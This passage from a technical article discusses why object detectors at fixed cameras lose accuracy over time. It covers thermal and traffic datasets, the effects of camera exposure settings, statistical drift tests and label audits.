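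*LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the enlarged dataset, with more than a million frames and almost seven million labelled boxes. These totals match those on Nikolov and colleagues' project page for the extended 2022 dataset, which covers 1,689 clips from 188 days. The enlargement therefore seems to have added labels rather than footage from another year. Each two-minute clip supplies about 630 frames on average, so the number of days is a better guide than the number of frames to how much independent data the dataset contains.

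A new competition based on LTDv2 ran from October to December 2025. According to the RWS workshop's *Challenge* page (2025), the organisers scored both overall mAP and consistency over time. In the final phase, 14 teams submitted detections. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures still varied with the month, and that the main errors were badly placed boxes and wrong classes.

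Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, give monthly figures for a newer detector, YOLOv11m, on the same benchmark. During training they varied the brightness of the images but not the colour, because thermal images are greyscale. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the detector scored 61.0 in February and 43.8 in April. Its weighted score over the whole benchmark was 44.8, against 42.9 for the official baseline. This 1.9-point improvement is much smaller than the 17-point difference between the two months.

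### Why correlation with weather does not establish a cause

Nikolov and colleagues compared their models' results with the weather, the time of day and the amount of movement in the scene. Temperature and humidity correlated most strongly and consistently with the results, followed by movement and the difference between day and night, while wind and rain mattered little.

The strongest of these correlations, however, are with the autoencoders' reconstruction error. For the simple autoencoder, the correlation was 0.68 with temperature, 0.64 with humidity and 0.55 with day or night. The correlations were weaker for object detection. YOLOv5's F1 score had a correlation of 0.26 with both temperature and humidity, so a straight-line fit on either variable would account for about 7% of the variation in the score (0.26²). For Faster R-CNN, the correlation was 0.35 with temperature and 0.46 with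 humidity. YOLOv5's score had no statistically significant correlation with day or night, and its correlation with movement was significant on only one of two correlation measures.

The researchers also ran Granger tests, which check whether a variable can be predicted better when another variable's past values are added to its own. They used a linear version and two based on neural networks. Temperature passed one of the three tests for YOLOv5 and none for Faster R-CNN. The day-or-night variable passed all three for Faster R-CNN and none for YOLOv5. Movement passed none for either detector. The researchers acknowledge that passing such a test establishes only predictive causality. A common cause that affects temperature first and detection later would produce the same result.

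In Aalborg, the season is an obvious common cause. As the weather warms, the days also get longer, people dress differently and more of them may come to the harbour. The training month is another difficulty, because both detectors were trained on the coldest month and warm frames were therefore also unlike the training data. If they had been trained on August, low scores might have coincided with cold weather instead.

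Average monthly scores also do not simply rise or fall with temperature. YOLOv5 scored almost the same in April, which averaged 4.5°C, as in August, which averaged 16.9°C. Humidity alone does not explain the results either. April was the most humid month in the 2021 data, averaging 97%, and both detectors did badly in it. In the 2022 competition, however, Johansen and colleagues found that detectors did better in humid conditions, possibly because cloud makes the scene more uniform.

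There is still a plausible physical mechanism. Parola, Johansen and colleagues explain in *Meta-token Learning for Thermal Object Detection with Transformers* that this type of camera periodically rescales the image to keep the contrast within the scene high, so a given temperature has no fixed brightness. A person can appear bright against a cold quay and dark against one that the sun has heated.

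The same researchers found that detectors did not improve when trained to predict the weather as an extra task, but improved somewhat when given weather records as an extra input. This does not establish the cause, because weather records would also help if they only indicated the season. A better test would compare frames from the same week and hour, with similar numbers of people but different temperatures. Another would train one detector on February frames and one on August frames to see whether the link with temperature reverses.

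### One New York intersection, three years apart

Turkcan, Zang and colleagues (2024) measured how detection accuracy changed over time at an ordinary traffic camera in *Constellation Dataset*. The camera looks down on a Manhattan intersection from the side of a building, and software converts the view to a directly overhead one. The dataset has 13,314 labelled images from 2019/2020 and 2023. The researchers trained one YOLOv8x detector on each period and tested both detectors on both periods. The table gives the average precision for each class and the mean across classes, out of 100.

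| Training footage | Test footage | Pedestrians | Vehicles | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/2020 | 2019/2020 | 74.4 | 99.0 | 86.7 |
| 2019/2020 | 2023 | 77.8 | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| 2023 | 2019/2020 | 59.7 | 97.2 | 78.5 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 92.8 |

On the 2023 test images, the older detector scored 85.6 mAP, 7.2 points below the 92.8 of a detector trained on 2023 footage. An operator who followed only the older detector would have seen its mAP fall by 1.1 points, from 86.7, and might have decided to leave it alone. Its score for pedestrians even rose. Pedestrians were evidently easier to detect in the 2023 test images, and this hid most of the loss. Pedestrians, who are tiny in these images, account for more of the 7.2-point gap than vehicles do.

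The two training sets also differ in variety. The 2019/2020 images come from clips of 30 or 45 seconds, labelled at ten frames per second, and amount to about 12 minutes of video. In 2023, the researchers labelled one frame every 20 seconds, so 5,964 images cover about 33 hours. Greater variety could explain why the 2023 detector did better on 2023 images, but not why it did 8.2 points worse than the older one on 2019/2020 images. Each detector did better than the other on images from its own period, so something specific to the period must matter, although it could be the weather or the light on the few days sampled rather than a lasting change in the street.

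Turkcan and colleagues conclude that collecting new data regularly should be standard procedure. Their results support updating after three years, but they cover only two periods, so they cannot show whether the loss came gradually or all at once, or how often to update. The results also suggest that old footage is worth keeping. A YOLOv8x trained on both periods scored 93.0 on the whole test set, against 89.7 for the detector trained only on 2023 and 86.3 for the one trained only on 2019/2020. The combined training set was larger, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

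### Missing data and misleading half-lives

Researchers have been testing models across time for longer on other kinds of images. Yao, Choi and colleagues published the Wild-Time benchmark in 2022, in which models are trained on earlier data and tested on later data. It is useful for comparing training methods, but its two image tasks use American school yearbook portraits and satellite photographs, so it is not useful for predicting how quickly a street camera's detector will lose accuracy.

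As of 2026, there is still little public evidence from fixed cameras, especially for ordinary colour video. LTDv2 and Constellation each cover one camera. When Nikolov and colleagues surveyed datasets from stationary cameras in 2021, the largest apart from their own had 144 hours of video recorded over three weeks. StreamTrap covers many more cameras, but it consists of wildlife photographs, and its minimum coverage per camera is only half a seasonal cycle.

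The most important missing data is labelled video from many fixed cameras over several years. Without it, nobody can say how much the rate of accuracy loss varies between cameras, or how much of a typical loss is seasonal. An operator can start to fill this gap for their own cameras by labelling a small sample from each one every month, drawn from many days, and never using it for training.

For the same reason, operators should distrust any general "accuracy half-life" that a vendor quotes. A half-life assumes that a model loses the same fraction of its accuracy in every equal period. With January's score as the starting point and two months counted from February to April, the 2022 competition results give a half-life of 3.4 months for the baseline and 7.2 months for the winner, at the same camera. The same assumption gives more than 160 years for the older Constellation detector, whose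 mAP fell by 1.1 points in about three years. None of these figures predicts when a model will need replacing. A useful claim about loss over time specifies the task, cameras, training months and test months, and includes a newly trained model's score on the same images.

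## Tracing a loss to the camera, the scene or the objects

When accuracy at a camera has fallen and a change in class mix does not explain it, the cause may be the objects, the scene around them or the camera itself. The camera is worth checking first, because cleaning a lens or changing a setting takes much less work than labelling images and retraining a model.

### From the scene to the network

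The brightness, direction and colour of the light determine how well an object stands out from its background and where shadows fall. Fluorescent lamps on 60 Hz mains flicker 120 times a second, which most people cannot see but which can make one video frame brighter than the next. The camera's position and zoom determine the background behind an object and the number of pixels it covers. Dirt or poor focus blurs edges, and water on the lens can spread the glare of a headlamp across the frame.

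The aperture (the opening in the lens) and the exposure time control how much light the sensor records, and the gain controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. A wider aperture admits more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. A longer exposure time also brightens the image but smears anything that moves. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 centimetres in 1/4 second, which is about 20 pixels if a person 1.7 metres tall is 100 pixels tall in the image. In 1/120 second, the smear is less than one pixel.

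The third setting is gain, labelled ISO on many cameras, which amplifies the signal and its noise together. Brightness is roughly proportional to exposure time multiplied by gain, so halving the time and doubling the gain gives an equally bright image with less blur and more noise. *JOCA* (Yan, Bryson and Dansereau, 2025), a method for designing a camera together with its control software, keeps the gain as low as possible to limit noise.

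The camera's image processor then fills in colours, adjusts the white balance and suppresses noise, which can also remove fine texture. A firmware update can change this processing without anyone touching the camera. Compression discards more detail to save bandwidth. Finally, software shrinks the frame to the size the network accepts. Reducing a 4K frame from 3,840 to 640 pixels wide shrinks a person from 60 pixels tall to 10.

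Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of some of these steps in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They mounted five phones in front of one screen in a darkened room and classified all the photographs with the same network. Accuracy was similar across the phones, from 59% to 64%, but for roughly 15% of the pictures shown, the network was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. They call this share "instability".

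They then varied one step at a time. Saving the same raw images at three JPEG quality levels gave an instability of 7.6%, although accuracy changed by only half a point. Converting the raw images with two different programs, as a stand-in for two phones' image processors, gave 14.1%. Running the network on identical files on five phones gave 0.64%, and this disappeared with PNG files, probably because the phones decoded JPEGs differently. Accuracy can stay almost the same because some predictions become wrong while others become right, so an operator should compare outputs frame by frame as well as on average.

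### A diagnostic order

At an installed camera, the operator can also change only one factor and run the same frozen model before and after. If the change removes the loss, restoring the old setting should bring it back. If the loss does not return, something else, such as the weather, probably changed in the meantime. The checks below start with those that need no site visit.

1. Run archived frames from before the loss through the current software. If the outputs differ from the archived outputs, the cause is in the decoding, the resizing or the model file.
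2. Compare a current frame with one from the day of installation. A shifted view, soft edges or a haze over part of the image points to the mount, the focus or dirt.
3. Record compressed and uncompressed versions of the same frames, and compare the detections.
4. Check the firmware and settings against the installation record. Then lock the exposure time, gain and white balance, and compare the results with those in automatic mode.
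5. Add a steady lamp, or replace one that flickers.
6. Put a second camera with known good performance beside the first. If the model does equally badly on its images, the cause is probably in the scene or the objects.

To test whether a loss of accuracy comes from the scene or the objects, a colleague can walk the same route as a person in an older recording, wearing similar clothes. If the model detects the colleague as reliably as before but misses the electric scooters that have since appeared on the street, the objects are the more likely cause.

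Each comparison also needs a baseline for how much the outputs vary when nobody changes anything. In a test by Cidon and colleagues, a phone photographed a water bottle twice within about a second, without anyone touching it. The network labelled one photo "water bottle" and the other "bubble". The operator should therefore compare many frames per setting, recorded at several different times.

The harm from one fault can depend on which others are present. For example, noise from high gain is hard to compress, so a low bit rate may do little harm by day but much more at night.

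### Unstable detections in a static scene

In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022), Paul, Rao and colleagues from Purdue University and NEC Laboratories America eliminated possible causes by pointing network cameras at a motionless scene of 3D models of people and cars. The true number of objects never changed, so any change in the number of correct detections was an error. They divided the change in this number between neighbouring frames by the true number of objects and reported the largest value.

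A YOLOv5 detector varied by up to 17.4% on compressed video under fluorescent light. Taking uncompressed frames directly from the camera reduced this maximum to 13.0%, and also using a flicker-free lamp reduced it to 8.7%. Another detector, EfficientDet, still varied by up to 13.0% after both changes.

These figures correspond to changes of four, three and two objects in a scene of 23, and each comes from the single largest jump in a recording, so they are less precise than they look. The researchers also report statistically significant t-tests, but these compare the average number of detections rather than how much that number fluctuates, and they treat neighbouring frames as independent. Compression and flicker probably make detections less stable, but the size of each effect is uncertain.

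Paul and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the camera, which automatically adjusts exposure time and gain to make video look smooth to people. They compared two cameras facing the same scene, without compression or flicker. The largest change was 13.1% with an AXIS Q3515 and 4.4% with a PELCO SARIX IME322. Variation occurred with both cameras, and the threefold difference suggests that something in the camera matters. But the cameras also differ in lens, sensor and image processing. The PELCO figure corresponds to a single object, which random sensor noise could push above or below the detection threshold.

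A second test gives somewhat stronger support. Lowering the camera's maximum exposure time from 1/4 to 1/120 second reduced the largest change from 13.0% to 8.7%. However, the lower limit can also change the brightness and noise of every frame. The researchers did not log or lock exposure time and gain, and they describe this validation as partial. Automatic exposure also has little to adjust for in a still scene under steady light. Locking exposure time and gain would be a better test, because any remaining jumps could not come from automatic changes to them.

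Unstable detections make tracking less accurate, whatever their origin. When a detector loses an object and finds it again, the tracker counts it as a new one. On a street video with 29 real tracks, the original YOLOv5 produced 157 tracks. Retraining its last layer on 34,000 video frames from varied sites and weather reduced the number to 94.

### The same pictures under different camera settings

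In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) controlled the exposure settings. For their ImageNet-ES dataset, they displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the lamps on and off, using auto-exposure and many manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.

Unlike a screen, most objects don't emit their own light, so for the successor dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025) photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting conditions. The table gives accuracy in percent over 200 classes. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 are ordinary networks, while OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g are foundation models. The Lens method chooses the camera settings for each picture.

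| Network | Original pictures | Screen, auto-exposure | Screen, Lens | Prints, auto-exposure | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 43.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 21.8 | 45.9 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 45.5 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 82.9 |

With auto-exposure, the foundation models lose much less accuracy than the ordinary networks, but even DINOv2-g loses 10 points on the screen and 32 on the prints. Better camera settings can make up for a smaller network. In the 2024 experiments, EfficientNet-B0, with 5 million weights, reached 83.8% at its best manual setting, while OpenCLIP-h, with 632 million, reached 79.1% with auto-exposure. Baek and colleagues chose the best setting using the test pictures, so an operator choosing in advance would probably gain less.

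Real photographs worked better in training than digital imitations of camera faults. Adding two strong image-distortion methods to training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on digitally corrupted pictures from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing half the training images with photographs taken at varied settings raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8%.

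### Choosing camera settings for the model

Lens leaves the model unchanged and requires no labels or training. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, and the network classifies every photograph. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest confidence, meaning the largest probability the network assigns to any class. Averaged over 12 network configurations, Lens raised accuracy from 59.8% with auto-exposure to 85.6% on the screen photographs, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the prints.

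The main drawback is that taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres. Using only the 18 settings that are quickest to capture reduces this to 0.16 seconds, or about 2 metres. For the small ResNet-18, this left accuracy almost unchanged on the screen photographs (73.7%, against 73.8% with all 27) but lowered it on the prints from 34.6% to 25.1%. Baek and colleagues argue that classifying the photographs as one batch adds no inference overhead, but a busy edge server may have no spare capacity for the extra images.

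A fixed camera setting can sometimes do nearly as well as Lens. On the prints, the single setting that worked best across all networks and both datasets averaged 58.3%, 1.5 points below Lens. Finding it required labels, but an operator could label a small sample once and then lock the camera's exposure. On the screen photographs, the same setting reached 73.4%, 12 points below Lens.

Lens's advantage over auto-exposure may also depend on how the researchers took the photographs. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the pictures and photographed them in four new set-ups. On the original photographs of these 20 pictures, Lens scored 49.0% and auto-exposure 28.4%. In all four new set-ups, auto-exposure led by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Enlarging the prints raised accuracy with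 auto-exposure from 53.9% to 86.3%, so the number of pixels on the object mattered far more than the choice between Lens and auto-exposure.

In a pilot with real objects, auto-exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. The pilot used only four objects under three lighting conditions, so the gap equals between one and two of the 12 cases per network. Lens also chose from 288 settings, which gave it more chances to pick a photograph that the network classified confidently but wrongly.

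The original auto-exposure photographs often look dark. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the camera may have set its exposure for a large white background, leaving the small print too dark, but they could not check this without the uncropped photographs. Their first set-up is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. It also had a small print on a white page, yet auto-exposure came within 1.3 points of the best fixed setting. Cameras may measure light differently, however, so an operator should still check which part of the frame determines the exposure.

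Choosing the best setting for each picture with hindsight would have given 79% to 96% accuracy in the new set-ups. Some of this apparent room for improvement is luck, since a network with 27 attempts at a picture will sometimes get the label right by chance. In the original Lens experiments, choosing this way gave 95.4% on the screen photographs, more than the 90.7% that the same networks scored on the original pictures.

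A later method, MVP, combines several photographs (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Measurement Plasticity*). It selects the five whose early-layer embeddings have statistics closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It then makes cropped and flipped versions, keeps the 3% with the least uncertain predictions and takes a majority vote. With a version of CLIP, MVP's accuracy was 87.9% on the screen photographs and 67.3% on the prints, compared with 84.4% and 64.7% for Lens. Lens with a vote over five photographs reached 87.0% and 66.8%, so most of the gain came from voting. MVP still needs the scene to stay motionless while the camera takes several photographs.

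*ADEPT* (Kim, Yang and Kim, 2026) avoids this requirement on a moving robot that estimates distances from single images. A small network scores each frame as it arrives, and a controller uses recent scores to set the exposure time and gain for the next one. The controller limits exposure to 16 milliseconds during fast movement and 8 milliseconds during a spin to reduce blur. The average distance error was 6.1%, compared with 7.1% for built-in auto-exposure. Processing took 298 milliseconds per frame instead of 206, mostly because of the time spent changing the camera settings. The approach could suit traffic cameras, but the experiment did not test object detection.

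Other systems adjust how surveillance cameras process images. Paul, Sankaradas and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Video Analytics Accuracy via Real-time Automated Camera Parameter Tuning*, use reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward, to tune parameters that cameras do not set automatically. *APT* (2022) describes a similar system that works remotely over 5G and reports an average accuracy improvement of about 42% over factory settings. Such tuning is most likely to help where nobody has adjusted the camera since installation. Changing brightness or contrast after capture cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

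### Symptoms and fixes

None of these experiments measured the effect of lens dirt, resizing methods or video bit rate, so some rows of this table are based on how cameras work rather than on measured losses.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Physical fix |
|---|---|---|
| The view has shifted or objects have changed size | Knocked mount or altered zoom | Realign the camera using the installation frame |
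| Still objects look blurred or hazy | Dirt, water or poor focus | Clean the lens and refocus |
| Only moving objects look blurred, mostly at night | Long exposure time | Add light and limit the exposure time |
| Images are grainy after dark | High gain | Add light or open the aperture |
| The background looks right but objects are too dark or too bright | Exposure set for the wrong part of the frame | Move the metering area or lock a tested exposure |
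| Detections of parked cars come and go | Lamp flicker, compression or automatic settings | Replace the lamp, raise the bit rate or lock the settings, one at a time |
| Images are clear but one type of object is missed | New or altered objects | None, if a second camera gives the same result |

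## Noticing a loss when there are no labels

Operators check for a dirty lens or a knocked mount once they know that accuracy has fallen. After launch, a camera produces thousands of unlabeled images a day, so the first warning usually has to come from the images and the model's outputs.

### A changed input and a fallen accuracy

Software can test whether this week's images differ from a reference set, such as images from the weeks after installation. A difference does not mean the model makes more mistakes. Snow on a roof at the edge of the view changes many pixels but may not affect accuracy, because nobody walks there. Accuracy can also fall while the images look the same as before, for example when the rules at a site change.

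If the correct labels change while the images stay the same, the model's outputs also stay the same, as does anything computed from the images and outputs. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption about how labels relate to images, and an operator who uses such an estimate should know what that assumption is.

### Testing whether the images have changed

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of data and computes the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. The software raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 1%. Engineers more often test embeddings, confidence scores or predicted classes than raw pixels, because there are millions of pixels and most have little to do with the task.

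The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number per image, such as the model's confidence. Let F(t) be the share of reference images whose value is at most t, and G(t) the same share for the new images. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|

If nothing has changed and each set has n independent images, D exceeds about 1.63 × √(2/n) only 1% of the time. This threshold is 0.163 for 200 images per set and 0.007 for 100,000. With 100,000 images per set, a gap of less than one percentage point can raise an alarm, so the operator should look at the size of D as well as the p-value.

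An embedding contains hundreds of numbers. The software can run the test on each one and divide the alarm level by the number of tests. For 384 numbers, the level becomes 0.01 / 384, or about 0.00003. Testing each number separately still misses changes in how the numbers vary together. Suppose two of them were always both high or both low in the reference images, and now one is high whenever the other is low. If each number keeps the same distribution as before, D stays near zero for both, although none of the new embeddings resembles an old one.

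Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings and would detect that change. It needs a kernel k, a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With x and x′ as two different reference embeddings and z and z′ as two different new ones:

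MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(x, z)

If the average similarity is 0.60 among the reference images, 0.62 among the new ones and 0.55 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To get a p-value, the program pools all the embeddings, then splits them at random into two groups and recomputes MMD², perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the fraction of these random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the original. This test assumes that the images are independent.

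Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can miss errors on a rare class. If a new kind of scooter makes up 0.5% of the objects, a sample of 400 objects contains about two, which hardly change the averages that MMD compares, even if the model gets every scooter wrong. MMD also misses any change that the embedding does not capture. If the reference images come from summer afternoons, the test will raise an alarm every night, so each comparison needs reference images from a similar time of day and, where possible, a similar season.

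For predicted classes, the usual choice is the chi-squared test, which compares the number of outputs in each class with the number expected:

χ² = sum over classes of (observed − expected)² / expected

The earlier model is right on 95% of people and 70% of vehicles, so when 80% of the objects are people, it outputs "person" 82% of the time. If only 74 of 100 independent predictions are "person", instead of the expected 82, χ² is 8²/82 + 8²/18 = 4.3, which is above the 5% limit of 3.84 for two classes.

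This test can miss a loss of accuracy when errors cancel out. If fog lowers accuracy to 92% on people and 58% on vehicles, the model still outputs "person" for 0.80 × 92% + 0.20 × 42% = 82% of objects, even though overall accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%.

### Estimating the new class mix

When the predicted mix does change, the operator may want to know the true one. Lipton and colleagues showed how to recover it under label shift. They start from a confusion matrix C, a table of how often the model gives each output for each true class, which an engineer measures once on labelled images. If π is the list of true class shares and q the list of output shares, then:

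q = C × π, so π = C⁻¹ × q

For people and vehicles, this takes one equation. The model outputs "person" for 95% of people and 30% of vehicles, so if the true share of people is π, the share of "person" outputs is q = 0.95π + 0.30(1 − π), and therefore π = (q − 0.30) / 0.65. If 43% of the outputs are "person", the true share of people is 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%. Weighting the model's accuracy on each class by its share, 20% people and 80% vehicles, gives the 75% calculated earlier.

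Dividing by 0.65 also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 independent outputs, the standard error is 1.6 points for the 43% and 2.4 points for the estimated share. For a weak model that outputs "person" for 60% of people and 50% of vehicles, the divisor would be only 0.10, and the standard error of the estimated share would grow to about 16 points.

The method assumes that each class looks as it did when the engineer measured C, and that no new class has appeared. Suppose the mix stays at 80% people but glare lowers accuracy on people from 95% to 75%. The model then outputs "person" 66% of the time, and the formula estimates the share of people at 55% and accuracy at 84%. The true figures are 80% and 74%. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the images within each class still look the same, which is hard to check without looking at some of them.

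### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. A model calibrated on the source images is often poorly calibrated on shifted ones, where many networks remain confident while making more mistakes.

Average thresholded confidence corrects for some of this. On labelled source images, an engineer finds the threshold t at which the share of predictions with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy. The estimate for new images is the share above the same threshold:

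estimated accuracy = share of new images with confidence > t

Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 source images, and exactly 900 of its confidence scores are above 0.62. If 78% of next month's scores are above 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method assumes that the number of low-confidence predictions still matches the number of errors, though the low-confidence predictions need not be the wrong ones.

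Confident mistakes break this assumption. If the model labels every new scooter "bicycle" with a confidence of 0.95, each scooter raises the estimated accuracy while lowering the actual accuracy. Detectors also give no confidence score to objects they miss, so a detector that misses half the pedestrians in fog can still have high average confidence in the boxes it draws. Jeon and colleagues tested confidence as a predictor on StreamTrap, and the section on fine-tuning covers their results.

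### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Comparing two models trained separately for the same task can show a minimum error rate without labels. When they give different labels to an image, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the images, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so their average error is at least 15%. This assumes only that each image has one correct label. The comparison gives no upper limit, because both models can give the same wrong label.

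A method known as agreement-on-the-line produces an actual estimate. For some shifts, a plot of many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy is close to a straight line, once a transformation has stretched the ends of the scale. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the normal distribution function:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Where source and target accuracy follow this line, agreement between pairs of models tends to follow a line with nearly the same slope a and intercept b. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so an engineer can fit a and b from several pairs, then use each model's known source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy. If the fit gives a = 1 and b = −0.6, a model with 90% source accuracy has an estimated target probit of 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.68, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 75%.

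The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not hold for the hospital slides in Camelyon17, where models that did equally well at the known hospitals scored very differently at the new one. Shared training data can also hide errors, because two detectors trained only on February footage may miss the same people in August and so agree perfectly. It is better to compare models with different architectures and training sets, although an edge server may not have the computing power to run a second model.

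### The arithmetic of alarms

An operator who runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate daily on each of 500 cameras gets 500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a day on average, or about 1,800 a year, even if no camera ever changes. The chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%.

Most alarms will then be false. If one camera in the network changes each day and the test detects the change 90% of the time, the operator receives 0.9 true alarms and about 5 false ones a day, so only 15% of alarms are real.

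Correlated frames cause many more false alarms if the test treats them as independent. A test that raises an alarm when an average moves by more than 2.58 standard errors should raise a false alarm 1% of the time. With a design effect of 4, the true standard error is twice the assumed one, so the limit is only 1.29 true standard errors. Chance variation exceeds that on about 20% of days, which means roughly 100 false alarms a day from 500 cameras.

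Taking one frame every few minutes reduces the correlation between frames. For MMD, the program can shuffle whole hours or days instead of single frames. The most direct remedy is to run the test on many pairs of days when the cameras were known to work well, and set the limit so that only 1% of those pairs exceed it. One camera rarely has enough such days for a reliable 1% limit, so the operator may have to pool data from similar cameras.

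A stricter level also reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Dividing 1% by 500 gives one false alarm every 100 days across the network. The limit rises from 2.58 to 4.26 standard errors, so a change must be about 65% larger to reach it. Another option is to wait for two alarms on consecutive days. If the days were independent, this would reduce false alarms from five a day to one every 20 days, but a week of rain can affect all seven days. The delay may be acceptable for counting traffic but is clearly too long for steering a car.

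When 80 cameras raise an alarm on the same morning, the weather or a software release is a more likely cause than 80 separate faults. Grouping alarms by time, camera type and firmware version lets the operator investigate them as one event.

### Settling an alarm with a few labels

A small audit sample can settle whether accuracy has fallen. Someone draws images at random from the period since the alarm, labels them without seeing the model's outputs and compares the score with the earlier one. If the earlier accuracy was p₀ and the operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to p₁, with a 5% risk of reporting a fall that did not happen, the number of independent images is about:

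n = [(1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 70 labeled images, and detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250. At ten seconds per image, labeling 70 images takes about 12 minutes. Checking five alarms a day this way would take one person about an hour, while checking the 100 a day from uncorrected frames would take more than 19 hours.

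If the model is right on 78 of 100 audited images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 86%. This excludes the earlier accuracy of 90%, so the operator can start looking for the cause. With 87 correct, the interval is 80% to 94%, which is consistent with either no change or a loss of several points, so the operator should label more images or accept the uncertainty.

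How the sample is drawn matters as much as its size. Sampling only the least confident predictions makes almost any model look bad. The images should come from many hours, and for a detector they must include frames where it found nothing, since those may contain objects it missed. Rare classes need extra images, because a class that makes up 2% of the objects appears about twice in a sample of 100 objects. If the site's rules may have changed, the labeller also needs to know the current ones.

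If accuracy has held up, adding the new images to the reference set keeps the same harmless change from raising another alarm. Auditing only after alarms would never reveal the losses that the tests miss. The small monthly sample from every camera, recommended earlier for tracking drift, can reveal them.

### WildFiT's two detectors

A camera trap in a remote reserve often has no network connection and nobody nearby to label an audit sample. Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues designed WildFiT for this setting (*In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation*, 2024). It runs on the device and decides when to update a small species classifier. At three Serengeti locations, they found that accuracy fell by 9 to 28 points between the first and last third of the footage.

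WildFiT monitors the background and the class mix separately. Animals appear rarely, but a fixed camera can photograph the empty scene at any time. The background detector compares each new empty image with the most recent one taken within an hour of the same time of day, so that the daily cycle doesn't raise alarms. It tests whether the pixel values follow the same distribution and stores the new background if the p-value is below 0.05. The class detector collects 100 predictions and uses a chi-squared test, also at 0.05, to compare their mix with the mix at the last update.

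At that level, chance alone would flag about one unchanged background in 20, and probably more, since neighbouring pixels are not independent. A false alarm does little harm because a second check comes before any retraining. For this check, WildFiT pastes stored cut-outs of animals onto recent backgrounds, so it has the correct label for every synthetic image and can measure the classifier's accuracy on them. When the mix of species changes, it reweights the accuracies already stored for each species and needs no new images. The device retrains only if the estimated accuracy has dropped since the last update. The check is up to 160 times faster than a round of retraining and uses up to 200 times less energy.

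Rastikerdar and colleagues compared this with retraining at fixed intervals, averaging over 27 locations. For background changes, WildFiT was up to 1.5% more accurate for the same number of updates, and they report that it needs 50% fewer updates overall. Good timing mainly saves energy, and it affects accuracy far less than whether the model is updated at all. In a separate test at the same 27 locations, retraining on synthetic images raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 90.5%.

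The synthetic check assumes that the animals look the same as before and only their surroundings change. It cannot reveal a loss on a species with no cut-outs, or on animals that have grown a winter coat. The class detector depends on the classifier's predictions, so if long grass makes the classifier label empty scenes as gazelles, the detector will falsely register an influx of gazelles.

### Three signals for a moving robot

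*When to Adapt* (Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues, September 2026) describes a detector for segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object class. The robot in the study moves between indoor and outdoor spaces and carries a library of adapters, small sets of extra weights that each suit one kind of scene. An earlier method, SemLA, chooses and merges adapters for every frame, which is too slow for a robot's computer. The new detector uses three signals to detect when changing adapters is worthwhile.

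The first signal measures visual change. For each frame i, CLIP computes an embedding Fᵢ, and the detector compares it with a running memory M of earlier frames:

Pᵢ = 1 − cos(Mᵢ₋₁, Fᵢ), where Mᵢ = 0.99 × Mᵢ₋₁ + 0.01 × Fᵢ

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so P rises as the view becomes less familiar. At this rate, a frame's weight in the memory halves after about 69 more frames. The detector smooths P and looks for a sharp rise, but it waits until the trend turns downwards before sending the signal, to avoid choosing adapters while the robot is still going through a door.

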